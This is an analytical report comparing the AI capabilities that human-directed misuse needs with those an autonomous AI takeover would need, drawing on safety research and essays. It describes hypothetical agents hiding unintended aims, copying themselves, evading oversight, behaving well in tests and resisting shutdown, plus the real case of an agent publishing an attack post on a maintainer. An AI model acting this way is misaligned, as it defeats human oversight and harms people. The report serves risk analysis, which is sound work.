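# Why human-directed misuse of AI needs fewer AI capabilities than an autonomous AI takeover

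## AI as a person's instrument and AI as an actor of its own

In misuse of artificial intelligence (AI), a person or group intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. In an autonomous takeover, an AI system gains lasting control over humanity in pursuit of goals that no person gave it. A common argument when comparing the two risks is that misuse needs fewer AI capabilities and so will probably arrive sooner. A person who sets out to cause mass harm already has a motive, money, a body and the freedom to buy supplies in person, and may lack only expert knowledge. An AI system acting on its own would have to supply or obtain all of these.

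The view is plausible, but it depends on what the words mean, and people in the field use several of them loosely.

### Whose intention

This report concerns general-purpose AI systems, which can write, program and answer questions in many fields. Developers build both chatbots and agents on the same kind of model. A chatbot stops after replying to a person, while an agent works through a task step by step with little or no help, running programs, browsing the web and sending messages.

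*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers of such systems by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that training has left in a model. It separates both categories from mistakes, such as an agent overloading a power line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, and from structural risks, where many people and systems interact badly and no single one is at fault.

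*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a fictional case of misuse. An extremist group has tried for years to make a virus that would kill large numbers of people, but has failed because it lacks the expertise. Then a biotechnology company's AI model leaks onto the internet. The group uses the model to get the design and instructions it needs, makes the virus and chooses where to release it, killing millions. The model contributes a great deal, but the aim, the persistence and the physical work come from the group.

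In one hypothetical autonomous takeover, a large company hands most of its research and computer operations to AI agents. Training has left the agents with an aim that nobody chose, and nobody has noticed because they do good work and their reports look fine. They place copies of themselves on computers outside the company, earn money online and pay people to run errands for an employer they never meet. By the time officials try to switch the agents off, power grids and payment systems depend on them, and the agents use that dependence to defeat every attempt. No person in this scenario wants the outcome, and the agents have to do many difficult things well to bring it about.

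Human-directed takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting control, falls between these two. It counts as misuse because people intend it, but it results in lasting control, as an autonomous takeover does. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens, and explain why AI might make it easier. Regimes have always needed huge numbers of willing functionaries to watch and control a population. AI could do much of that work, and it could help a regime survive moments of weakness, such as a dictator's death, that brought down earlier ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates the same three dangers in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which Gizmodo reported lists "autonomy risks", "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power".

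The DeepMind definition also leaves out one kind of human-directed takeover. If the leaders of an AI company used their own model to seize power, they would not be acting against the developer's intent, because they are the developer. A definition based on a person's intention to do harm, whoever that person is, covers this case.

"Loss of control" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments commissioned from more than a hundred experts, use it for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Takeover is the extreme case. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine control, from a passive one, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. Other writers use the term more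 broadly. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe concerns ranging from present-day risks to existential ones, and from an AI system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's hands to a gradual loss of human influence. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 code of practice for companies with the most advanced models, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could describe one misbehaving system in one data centre. A claim that loss of control is near or far off means little unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

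### Capability, propensity and access

A capability is something an AI system can do reliably when it, or its user, tries. Bengio and colleagues add that a capability holds under specific conditions. The same model may manage a task with good software tools and fail without them, so a test that gives the model poor tools can miss a capability.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it could do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but hardly ever do so unless a user asks. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this difference. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate well, but it had learned a slightly different goal from the one its trainers intended.

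Access is what people permit the system to reach. Bengio and colleagues divide an AI's setting into the importance of the systems it touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and its authorisation to take particular steps such as running code or moving money. An agent with a cloud-computing account has the opportunity to set up new machines and copy itself onto them, while a customer-service chatbot running the same model does not.

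Active loss of control, in their analysis, requires three things together: enough capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a setting that gives the AI the chance. Misuse involves the same ingredients, but a person can supply some of them. The extremists in the story needed a model that could help and would follow their instructions, even if it had no harmful aims of its own. They could reach laboratories, suppliers and public places themselves, so the model's own access hardly mattered.

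A model's propensity still matters in misuse. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that always refused would be useless to an attacker. The attacker must get around the refusals or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Still, misuse can work with an obedient model that has no aims of its own, while an autonomous takeover cannot.

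The European code makes the same division. Its list of capabilities includes offensive hacking, long-range planning and the evasion of oversight. A second list covers propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals. A third covers circumstances, such as access to tools, the level of human supervision, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious people. In the code's terms, a model can therefore become more dangerous without changing, because more people with bad aims can gain access to it.

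A model's uplift is how much it adds to what a person could do without it. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how people perform on a task with an AI system and with some baseline, usually the internet without AI. Suppose 10 of 100 beginners complete a task with ordinary web searches, and 25 of another 100 complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 25 of the first group had succeeded too, the uplift would be zero, however well the model scored on an examination in the subject. Much of the debate concerns knowledge uplift, which consists of information, explanation and advice and leaves the physical work to the person.

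How much uplift a model gives depends on who uses it. A model that raises a beginner to the level of a graduate student may not help a professor at all. The European code allows for this in its treatment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counts a model as a risk if the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the harm they could achieve. The first criterion covers people who could not have acted before, and the second also covers people who already could.

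Autonomous takeover has no equally natural measure, because uplift assumes a person who attempts the task and would do it worse without AI. For an AI acting alone, the relevant test is whether it can complete the whole task, including the parts a human attacker would hardly notice doing.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a catastrophe, which has devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, from an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover. They count a permanent dystopia as existential, as well as extinction. The word "catastrophe" therefore covers a single attack with mass deaths, a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions and leaves societies to rebuild, and a permanent loss of human control in which most people could conceivably still be alive.

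*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out three degrees in order of severity: "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. The report does not treat deviation as loss of control proper, though some contained instances may give early warning of worse. Only strict loss of control is both permanent and global. Autonomous takeover, as defined above, falls into this category.

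Comparisons of the two dangers often ignore how differently their standard stories end. The misuse story is an attack that leaves many dead, and in the version that Hendrycks and colleagues tell, nobody yet knows whether the virus will be contained. The takeover story ends with humanity permanently out of power. Misuse looks far easier, partly because killing a great many people is a smaller undertaking than ruling the survivors indefinitely, whether a person or an AI is in charge. The harm from an attack remains even if the attacker dies in it or goes to prison the next day, while whoever takes over has to keep defeating opposition to stay in power.

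A fairer comparison holds the outcome fixed. A person who uses AI to cause mass death should be compared with an AI system that causes the same deaths on its own initiative and may then be shut down. For lasting control, an autonomous takeover should be compared with one directed by a person. The person probably still has an advantage in both comparisons, because they supply things the AI would otherwise need, but the advantage should be smaller than in the usual comparison.

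### Between instrument and actor

Some uses of AI fall between close human direction and full autonomy. A person may give an agent a broad goal, check on it occasionally, and eventually stop checking.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh turned down a small performance improvement from an account named crabby-rathbun, evidently run by an AI agent. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, later published what the agent's anonymous operator had told him. The operator said they had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, then supervised it mostly with replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file describing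 the agent's character told it to hold strong opinions, not to back down, and not to be an asshole. The file didn't mention attacking anyone, and the operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it was published.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The pace of the work supports the first figure, because the code, the attack and a later apology all fell within one continuous stretch of 59 hours, faster than a person could have researched and written them by hand. But no one can verify the operator's account, and no full log of the agent's activity is public. Even if the agent acted without direction, Shambaugh cannot tell whether the operator wrote the combative lines in the character file or the agent added them,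 since the agent could edit the file. If the operator's account is true, this was not misuse, because no person intended the harm. It was hardly a small-scale takeover either, since the operator could have switched the agent off on any of the six days it kept running after the post.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an open-source project that turned OpenAI's GPT-4 model into an agent a month after its release in 2023 and instructed it to "destroy humanity" and "establish global dominance". The agent gathered material on nuclear weapons and posted some tweets, but it could not plan far ahead, break into computers or spread, and the attempt failed. By the definitions above, this was attempted misuse because a person chose the goal. But that person contributed almost nothing else, so to succeed, the agent would have needed nearly every capability that an autonomous takeover requires.

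An AI can also initiate a mixture of misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle its parameters out of the developer's computers. Bengio and colleagues point out that people might also deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice, because they think less human control would be good, or because they have grown attached to an AI and want to free it.

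A case counts as misuse when a person chose the goal, even if the AI does all the work. Misuse therefore requires less of the AI only to the extent that the person does part of the work. If the person delegates everything, the AI must be able to do all the work an autonomous AI would, although the person has still supplied the intention.

### Two questions

Whether misuse needs fewer AI capabilities than takeover depends on what each route to a given outcome requires and how much of that a person can provide.

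Even if misuse needs fewer AI capabilities than takeover, it may not happen first, because its timing also depends on people. A model might be good enough to help with an attack for years before anyone with the will, patience and means tries to use it that way, and the developer's safeguards may stop those who do. Takeover requires a system with both the ability and a harmful propensity, but it does not require a person who intends harm. If AI capabilities rise fast enough, the interval between a model that could help an attacker and one that could act alone might also be short, in which case misuse would become possible only slightly earlier than takeover.

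## The argument from what people already supply

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) briefly notes that an AI model need not have every ability a disaster would require, because the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing one. The researchers wanted developers to test new models for abilities that could contribute to a disaster, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, building other AI systems, awareness of the model's own situation, and spreading to computers outside the developer's control. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these.

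Someone who wants a weapon can already make plans and lie to a supplier, so they don't need a model that can do either. They also don't need a model that can tell a test from real use, an ability that Shevlane and colleagues listed because it would help a misaligned system evade oversight. Even the list's entry on weapons describes a model that assembles a biological weapon "with human assistance" or gives someone else instructions.

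They also proposed a rule of thumb that treats a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Assuming misuse gives the model the help of a person who can supply physical labor, money and a plan, while misalignment adds only a harmful aim. A model could therefore count as highly dangerous on the first assumption years before it did on the second.

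### Moving the planning to a person

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists three conditions an AI system would need to meet before people should worry about it seeking power over them. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. "Agentic planning" means making and carrying out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of how the world works. "Strategic awareness" means that this model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

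AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. His rough standard for strategic awareness is that a system can work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning in his sense unless it chose its words to advance some objective of its own.

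Carlsmith treats the conditions as closer to necessary than sufficient, and doubts that any threshold is both. They are necessary for an AI to seek power on its own, because without planning and strategic awareness it has no reason to, however good it is at chemistry or hacking. In human-directed misuse, the reason comes from a person who already wants power or wants many people dead.

A general planning a coup could use an AI model that breaks into computers and forges messages better than any human specialist, but has no goals and doesn't understand what a coup is for. The general knows which garrisons will stay loyal, decides when to move, and tells the model what to do at each step. The coup may succeed even though the model meets only one of the three conditions. Carlsmith's business-plan writer, which doesn't count as an agent in his scheme, could also be useful to this general.

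The general and the model together have all three properties, so the danger still comes from a capable, planning, strategically aware agent. Carlsmith's definitions allow for this, since he counts agents made up mainly of people, such as nations and companies, as human. But this doesn't change how soon the danger could arrive. Generals could plan coups before computers existed, so AI developers don't have to build that ability.

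The division of labour also affects how people can reduce the danger. Police can watch, deter or arrest the general, who also has only enough attention to direct a limited number of AI systems at once. Shah and colleagues divide their defences in the same way. They expect the right remedies against someone who deliberately uses AI to cause a loss of control to resemble those against terrorists who use AI to develop weapons more than those against a misaligned model.

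*What is autonomy and how does it lead to greater risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the difference between autonomous agents and simpler goal-directed systems as a matter of degree. For example, a general could do most of the planning by approving every step, or almost none by giving the system only the goal of winning.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) treats the ability to keep going despite monitoring as a factor in loss of control, separate from motive and capability. A malicious user also handles part of the evasion, since they must hide the plan from the police and from the company that runs the model.

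### An expert adviser for a non-expert

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, turned the general idea into something a developer could test for. A tripwire, in his usage, is an AI capability dangerous enough that a developer should have strong safeguards in place before going further. The first on his list is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, interactively and as effectively as a human expert would, so that the person has a substantial chance of success. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

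The person he describes has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise or experience in the field. In an earlier paper for the Carnegie Endowment, his rough estimates were $50,000, six months, and a chance of success above 10 percent.

These assumptions leave the AI with a narrow job. Karnofsky pictures it as a remote worker who can talk, write code, make plans and use the internet, but can't do anything that depends on physical presence or personal relationships.

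His case rests on two factual claims. The first is that someone with the right expertise could make certain weapons on a modest budget, without materials that are particularly hard to get. The second, which he makes more cautiously, is that such an expert might be able to coach a relative novice remotely, especially by exchanging pictures and video. If both are right, a lack of expertise holds most would-be attackers back. Few people have that expertise, and even fewer both have it and would want to use it this way.

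Researchers can test the second claim without any AI. Karnofsky describes experiments in which an expert stands in for a future model. Volunteers attempt safe tasks that resemble the difficult parts of the real one, and only some of them can consult the expert by chat. If those volunteers did no better than the rest, they lacked something other than advice, and a very knowledgeable AI adviser might not help them much either. That result would count heavily against the argument, which assumes that people already have everything they need except advice.

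This may look like the old dual-use problem, in which knowledge and tools made for good purposes also serve bad ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei quotes the technologist Bill Joy, who warned 25 years earlier that new technologies would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals because using them would not require large facilities or rare raw materials.

An AI adviser differs from a textbook or a piece of equipment, however, because it can explain what the user doesn't understand and suggest why an attempt failed. Amodei compares the help he fears to technical support for someone who is bad with computers, but lasting weeks or months. Until now, a person who wanted that kind of help had to find a human expert, who might refuse or call the police. A model can also refuse, but anyone who has a version that doesn't can copy it at almost no cost and use it for advice in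 many fields.

The objection does have force when it comes to remedies, because existing controls still work against a person who has an AI adviser. Karnofsky points out that strict enough restrictions on key materials and technologies, such as made-to-order DNA, could make these weapons infeasible even with expert advice. "No AI risk is only about AI," he writes. Such restrictions take away something the person would have had to supply.

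### The argument as a proof

A few symbols show exactly how much follows from this. Let *R* be the requirement set of some route to catastrophe, meaning everything the route needs, whoever supplies it, with each item at the level the route needs. Let *H* be the part that people supply. The AI must supply the remainder, *R* − *H*. For each item *c* in the remainder, let *t*(*c*) be the year in which AI first reaches the necessary level. The route opens when the last of these items arrives:

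*T* = the latest *t*(*c*) among all *c* in *R* − *H*

Misuse requires AI to provide only the capabilities that people can't supply themselves. If an AI acting on its own needs all of those capabilities, at the same level, then misuse can't become possible later than an autonomous takeover. Once AI has everything it needs to take over on its own, it also has everything that misuse requires from it.

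The proof holds whatever the dates are. This is useful because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree on what combination or level of capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control. Applying the argument requires knowing only that *A* includes whatever misuse needs, not everything *A* contains.

The following example has seven components, and all its dates are invented. In the misuse case, a person supplies everything except expert knowledge.

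| What the route needs | Who supplies it in misuse | Year in which AI can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | AI | Year 2 |
| Money | Person | Year 3 |
| Long-range planning | Person | Year 4 |
| Staying hidden | Person | Year 5 |
| A harmful aim, held for months | Person | Year 6 |
| Supplies and entry to buildings | Person | Year 7 |
| Physical work | Person | Year 9 |

Misuse becomes possible in Year 2, seven years before the autonomous route does in Year 9. But this gap depends heavily on when each capability arrives. If expert knowledge arrived only in Year 12, both routes would become possible that year, because it would be the last capability each one required.

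How long the wait is also depends on the person. Someone who lacks both knowledge and the ability to plan has to wait until Year 4. Someone who wants to choose the goal and leave the rest to the AI has to wait until Year 9, when an AI can act alone. Whoever launched ChaosGPT in 2023 was roughly in this position.

How soon a person can misuse AI depends less on how many capabilities they lack than on which of those AI acquires last. A person who lacks knowledge, money, planning and concealment can begin in Year 5, while a person who lacks only physical help must wait until Year 9. So "misuse needs fewer capabilities" is a slightly misleading summary. The argument works because any capability that misuse requires from AI is one an autonomous AI would also need.

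Unlike the other rows of the table, a harmful aim is a propensity, and it doesn't improve year by year as knowledge or planning does. Depending on how well an AI is trained, it might never develop a harmful aim, which would rule out an autonomous takeover, or it might develop one in Year 1, when it is too weak to act on it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* reaches a compatible view by surveying particular dangers. It argues that many of the most dangerous capabilities might come before fully "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

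### Where the proof stops

The proof requires each item to be at the same level on both routes, but misuse may demand more of the AI's expert knowledge because the AI has to work through a beginner. In a takeover, an AI that directs trained technicians or runs automated equipment itself has to know the right next step. An AI coaching a beginner also has to explain that step, recognise from a blurry photograph or a muddled description that something has gone wrong, and think of a remedy the beginner can carry out.

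Suppose, in the example, that AI knows enough to direct technicians in Year 2 but can't make up for a beginner's mistakes until Year 10. The autonomous route still becomes possible in Year 9, but misuse now becomes possible a year later, because the single capability it needs from the AI is harder to achieve.

In other cases, a takeover may require a higher level of capability than misuse does. Carlsmith's first condition is that an AI outperforms the best humans, whereas Karnofsky's adviser only has to match a human expert. A person working with an AI may also notice errors that the AI would otherwise have to catch itself.

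*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) represents this with a function in which a user's effective capability depends on the user's own capability, the AI's capability, and the outside access available to the two of them. Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that the AI always helps, since unreliable advice can leave a user worse off. The function is more realistic than subtracting *H* from *R*, which treats the person and the AI as if each delivered finished parts, because how good the advice has to be depends on who receives it.

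Misuse also requires the user to get the model to cooperate, a requirement that an autonomous takeover doesn't have. Until someone manages that, misuse can't happen, which could delay it well past the date in the table.

The argument is also weaker when the misuse route ends in mass deaths and the autonomous route ends in lasting control, because there is then less reason to expect *M* to fall inside *A*. An AI could conceivably gain control through money, persuasion and people's dependence on it, without needing to know how to make a weapon.

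Comparing human misuse and AI takeover that aim at the same outcome restores much of the argument, but its strength then depends heavily on who the person is. A determined graduate with savings may have most of what a single attack requires, but would add almost nothing to an attempt to rule the world. A head of state would bring an army, a police force and people used to obeying orders.

Amodei similarly distinguishes seizing power from causing destruction. To seize power, an actor must become strong enough to overcome everyone else, so he worries most about actors that are already powerful or close to AI development. Even a weak actor can cause destruction if it is much harder to defend against than to cause. With destruction, he worries about small actors because there are so many of them.

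An AI might also use a method that no human could. Amodei imagines a future system running as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A person would not have time to direct a plan that required thousands of coordinated decisions within a few seconds, so the human planning skill included in the table would not help.

A user could supply only a goal and leave the rest to the AI. If an AI with its own harmful aim can carry out the plan, so can an equally capable AI that obeys a person with the same aim. Misuse then becomes possible at the same time as an autonomous takeover, or earlier if AIs can carry out the plan before any of them has a harmful aim of its own.

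But this argument holds only if the person has access to an equally capable AI. A company may use its newest model internally for some time before it sells access. If that model were misaligned, it could act from inside the company while everyone outside still had the previous one. Company insiders could also misuse the new model during that period, but terrorists would have to wait until the company sold access.

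The table also overstates the gap because it leaves out any human help the autonomous AI might get. People already give AI systems money, passwords and staff for good reasons. A company that lets an agent manage a budget, order supplies and send instructions to a warehouse has provided several of the seven items, and the gap shrinks as businesses provide more. A rogue AI might also recruit people to provide others.

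### From fewer capabilities to more attacks

Even where the proof holds, it shows only whether human-directed misuse or autonomous takeover can become possible first. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to attempt that one, or to succeed.

A simple calculation seems to show that misuse is also more likely to succeed. Suppose a route has seven parts, and each works with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all seven work is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. If the AI has to provide only one part, its contribution works with probability 0.8, nearly four times as high.

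But the person still has to complete the other six parts, and people fail too. If the person has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at each part, the overall chance of success is 0.21 again. If the person's chance is only 0.5 for each, the overall chance falls to about 0.0125, and an AI doing everything itself at 0.8 would be far more likely to succeed. Shevlane and colleagues remark that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail.

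The assumption of independence is also doubtful. An AI that plans well enough to succeed is probably also good at hiding and at managing money, so the parts would tend to succeed or fail together. At the extreme, if a single underlying level of skill decides all seven, the chance of complete success is 0.8, and multiplying the seven probabilities gives too low a figure.

Carlsmith also multiplies probabilities, but he estimates the probability of each of his argument's six steps assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In 2021 this gave him about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he raised to more than 10 percent in 2022. Sienicki and Sienicki reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and similar factors, because the importance of each factor varies by route.

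The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who try multiplied by their average chance of success, so the number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If nobody tries, the expected number is zero, however good the AI's advice is. If ten people try and each has a 10 percent chance, the level in Karnofsky's tripwire, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one success is 65 percent. If AI instead triples a chance of one in a thousand, the expected number for the same ten people is 0.03.

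AI could change how many people try as well as how likely they are to succeed, and Amodei's argument is mainly about the number who try. In his January 2026 essay, he suggests that the ability to cause mass death and the wish to do so may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such people rarely want to commit mass murder, although he names a few exceptions. The "disturbed loner" who does want to has usually lacked the skill. Amodei fears that an AI adviser would give the loner the specialist's ability without the specialist's reasons for restraint.

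Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that among a million adults, 1,000 could carry out such an attack and 100 would want to. If ability and motive were unrelated, we would expect one person in every ten million adults to have both. If people with the ability were ten times less likely than average to have the motive, the figure would drop to one in a hundred million. If AI then gave everyone the ability, all 100 people with the motive could act, 10,000 times as many as before. Even if only one in twenty of them had the money and patience to go through with it, the increase would be 500-fold.

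Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which is a difficulty for the claim that ability and restraint go together. Amodei replies that this is to be expected if attacks are hard, because only capable people succeed at them, and that less capable people would join in once AI removed the barrier. He points to school shootings, which require little skill. His reply explains why successful attackers are well educated, but it would not explain the same pattern among people who tried and failed or who joined violent groups without carrying out an attack. If they are well educated too, the link between ability and restraint is weaker than he supposes, and AI would make less difference by breaking it.

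Amodei thinks the best objection is one that critics seldom raise, which is that bad actors may not want to use AI for an attack even if it could help them. Someone drawn to violence may have no patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI explaining each step. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. He adds that methods of mass murder seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was more common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings in the 1990s and 2000s, and he sees no change in technology that would explain the switch.

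Amodei finds this too flimsy to rely on. Fashions change, and ideologically motivated terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers put great time and effort into their plans. One person with the motive would also be enough. Still, he thinks biological attacks probably won't happen the moment they become widely possible. He expects a serious risk to build up "across millions of people and a few years of time". If he is right, misuse could become possible well before an autonomous takeover does and still not produce a catastrophe until AI systems were able to act alone.

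The corresponding calculation for autonomous takeover would count AI systems with a harmful aim and an opportunity to act on it. Their aims would be much less independent of one another than people's are, because copies of a single AI model all come from the same training. A large enough human population will almost certainly include a few people who want mass death, most of them isolated and many of them incompetent. Millions of copies of an AI model might include no attackers if the training went well. If it went badly, a great many copies could have the same harmful aim and high level of skill, and could work together.

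## What an autonomous takeover would require of the AI

Even many copies of an AI model with the same harmful aim would need the means to act on it. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities that could help AI systems escape human control. They define each capability by what a system does and the effects of its behavior, so an AI can count as deceptive whether or not it has inner experience. The last column of the table below is about a person who uses an AI model as an adviser to plan an attack.

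| Capability | Use in a takeover | Who supplies it in misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: making and carrying out plans, using tools, delegating | Keeps a long campaign going when individual steps fail | The person, who can ask the AI for one step at a time |
| Deception: giving others false beliefs | Hides the AI's aims and actions from the people who run it | The person, who lies to suppliers and the police |
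| Theory of mind: working out what people believe and want | Shows the AI who suspects it and who might help it | The person, if the plan involves anyone else |
| Situational awareness: using information about itself and its setting | Lets the AI behave well in tests and wait for a real opportunity | Nobody, because the plan doesn't need it |
| Oversight evasion: getting around or disabling monitoring | Stops people from noticing or interrupting the plan | The person, although no company monitors an open-weight model on a private computer |
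| Persuasion: getting people to do or believe things | Wins over staff, officials and the public | The person, or nobody if they work alone |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation: making and maintaining copies or variants of itself | Keeps the AI running after people shut some copies down | The person, who pays for access or downloads the model |

The last column requires almost nothing of the AI because the list omits expert knowledge of weapons, which is what a lone attacker most wants from an AI. Bengio and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive and cover biological and chemical knowledge in a separate chapter on malicious use. Still, an AI could have all seven listed capabilities and be a poor biology tutor, and then the proof that misuse can't become possible later than takeover would not apply.

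Developers currently train general-purpose models on many subjects at once, so a model that could outwit its developers for years would probably also know a lot of biology. That could change if developers removed dangerous knowledge from their models while making them better at planning.

### How good the AI would have to be

Experts disagree about what a loss of control would require, starting with how intelligent the AI must be. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some writers expect it only once AI is more intelligent than humans, and others only from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The computer scientist Stuart Russell specifies only a "sufficiently capable machine".

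Researchers who agree that a capability matters may still disagree about what it includes. For example, many worry about autonomous replication and adaptation, but they dispute whether a system would have to copy itself to be dangerous in this way.

AI companies have set thresholds for some of the relevant capabilities, but the thresholds measure different things. Stix and colleagues compare two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's depended on whether a model had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of losing control. Thresholds also usually cover one capability at a time, so a system just below the thresholds for planning, deception and hacking would not trigger any of them, though it might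 be more dangerous than a system that is excellent at hacking but can't plan.

Few published scenarios are detailed enough to help establish what an autonomous takeover would require of the AI. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 gave enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction. They acknowledge that this method may favour extinction scenarios, because the cost of extinction is unusually simple to calculate. They also excluded human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, so their survey provides little evidence about takeovers that leave most people alive.

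One policy proposal is to work around the disagreement about what a takeover requires by restricting where people deploy AI systems, what the systems can reach and what they may do. The comparison with misuse can't avoid that disagreement. Counting capabilities won't show how much harder a takeover is, because nobody knows how many it needs or how demanding each one is.

### What such lists leave out

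A takeover also requires the AI to have a goal that power would help it achieve. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's accounts has little reason to seize a government. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes one goal that would suffice, a strong drive for self-preservation. An AI with this drive would want to ensure that people couldn't turn it off, and the surest way might be to stop depending on them and then prevent them from interfering.

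Training can produce aims that nobody intended, but the known examples are modest. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more accurate. A takeover would require a much more ambitious aim, such as gaining power over people. That aim would have to last for months or years, survive further training, and be strong enough to justify the risk of discovery.

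A takeover also requires someone or something to act in the physical world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a capable AI could hack robots to gain a physical foothold, though it describes robots at the time as rudimentary. Without enough robots that can do manual work, an AI needs people to do it.

An AI that wants lasting control also has to survive opposition from governments that have armies and can cut off electricity and networks.

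People might hesitate to use those powers, however. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable replacement. If a hospital network couldn't schedule operations without its AI, patients would die if it shut the AI down. The AI would then stay on more because of the network's past decisions than because of any skill at defending itself. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed procedures for switching over would make it easier to turn the AI off.

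### Keeping the power on

AI systems also depend on people to keep them running. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself, since people run the power stations that supply its electricity.

Chips are harder still. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes how the most capable AI systems rely on expensive chips from one dominant supplier. Another dominant company manufactures the chips, using equipment from other companies. They then go into large data centres that need a great deal of power and cooling. An AI with no human help would eventually have to reproduce this whole chain, along with the mines and transport that supply it.

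Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, calls a system that could do this "self-sufficient". In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she explains that it would include factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to operate them. If a plague killed everyone, the AI could keep its power stations running, repair whatever broke and continue to expand. None of the seven capabilities in the table comes close to this.

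There is some evidence that just keeping existing power stations running is difficult. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how survivors of a disaster might maintain an electricity supply. Most types of power station appear to need important equipment replaced regularly, and the study found little historical precedent for maintaining one without modern supply chains. Even the US military has sometimes needed more than a week to get backup generators running at bases cut off from the grid. The study calls its own review very shallow, and it concerns small groups of people rather than a large force of robots, but the need for spare parts would be the same.

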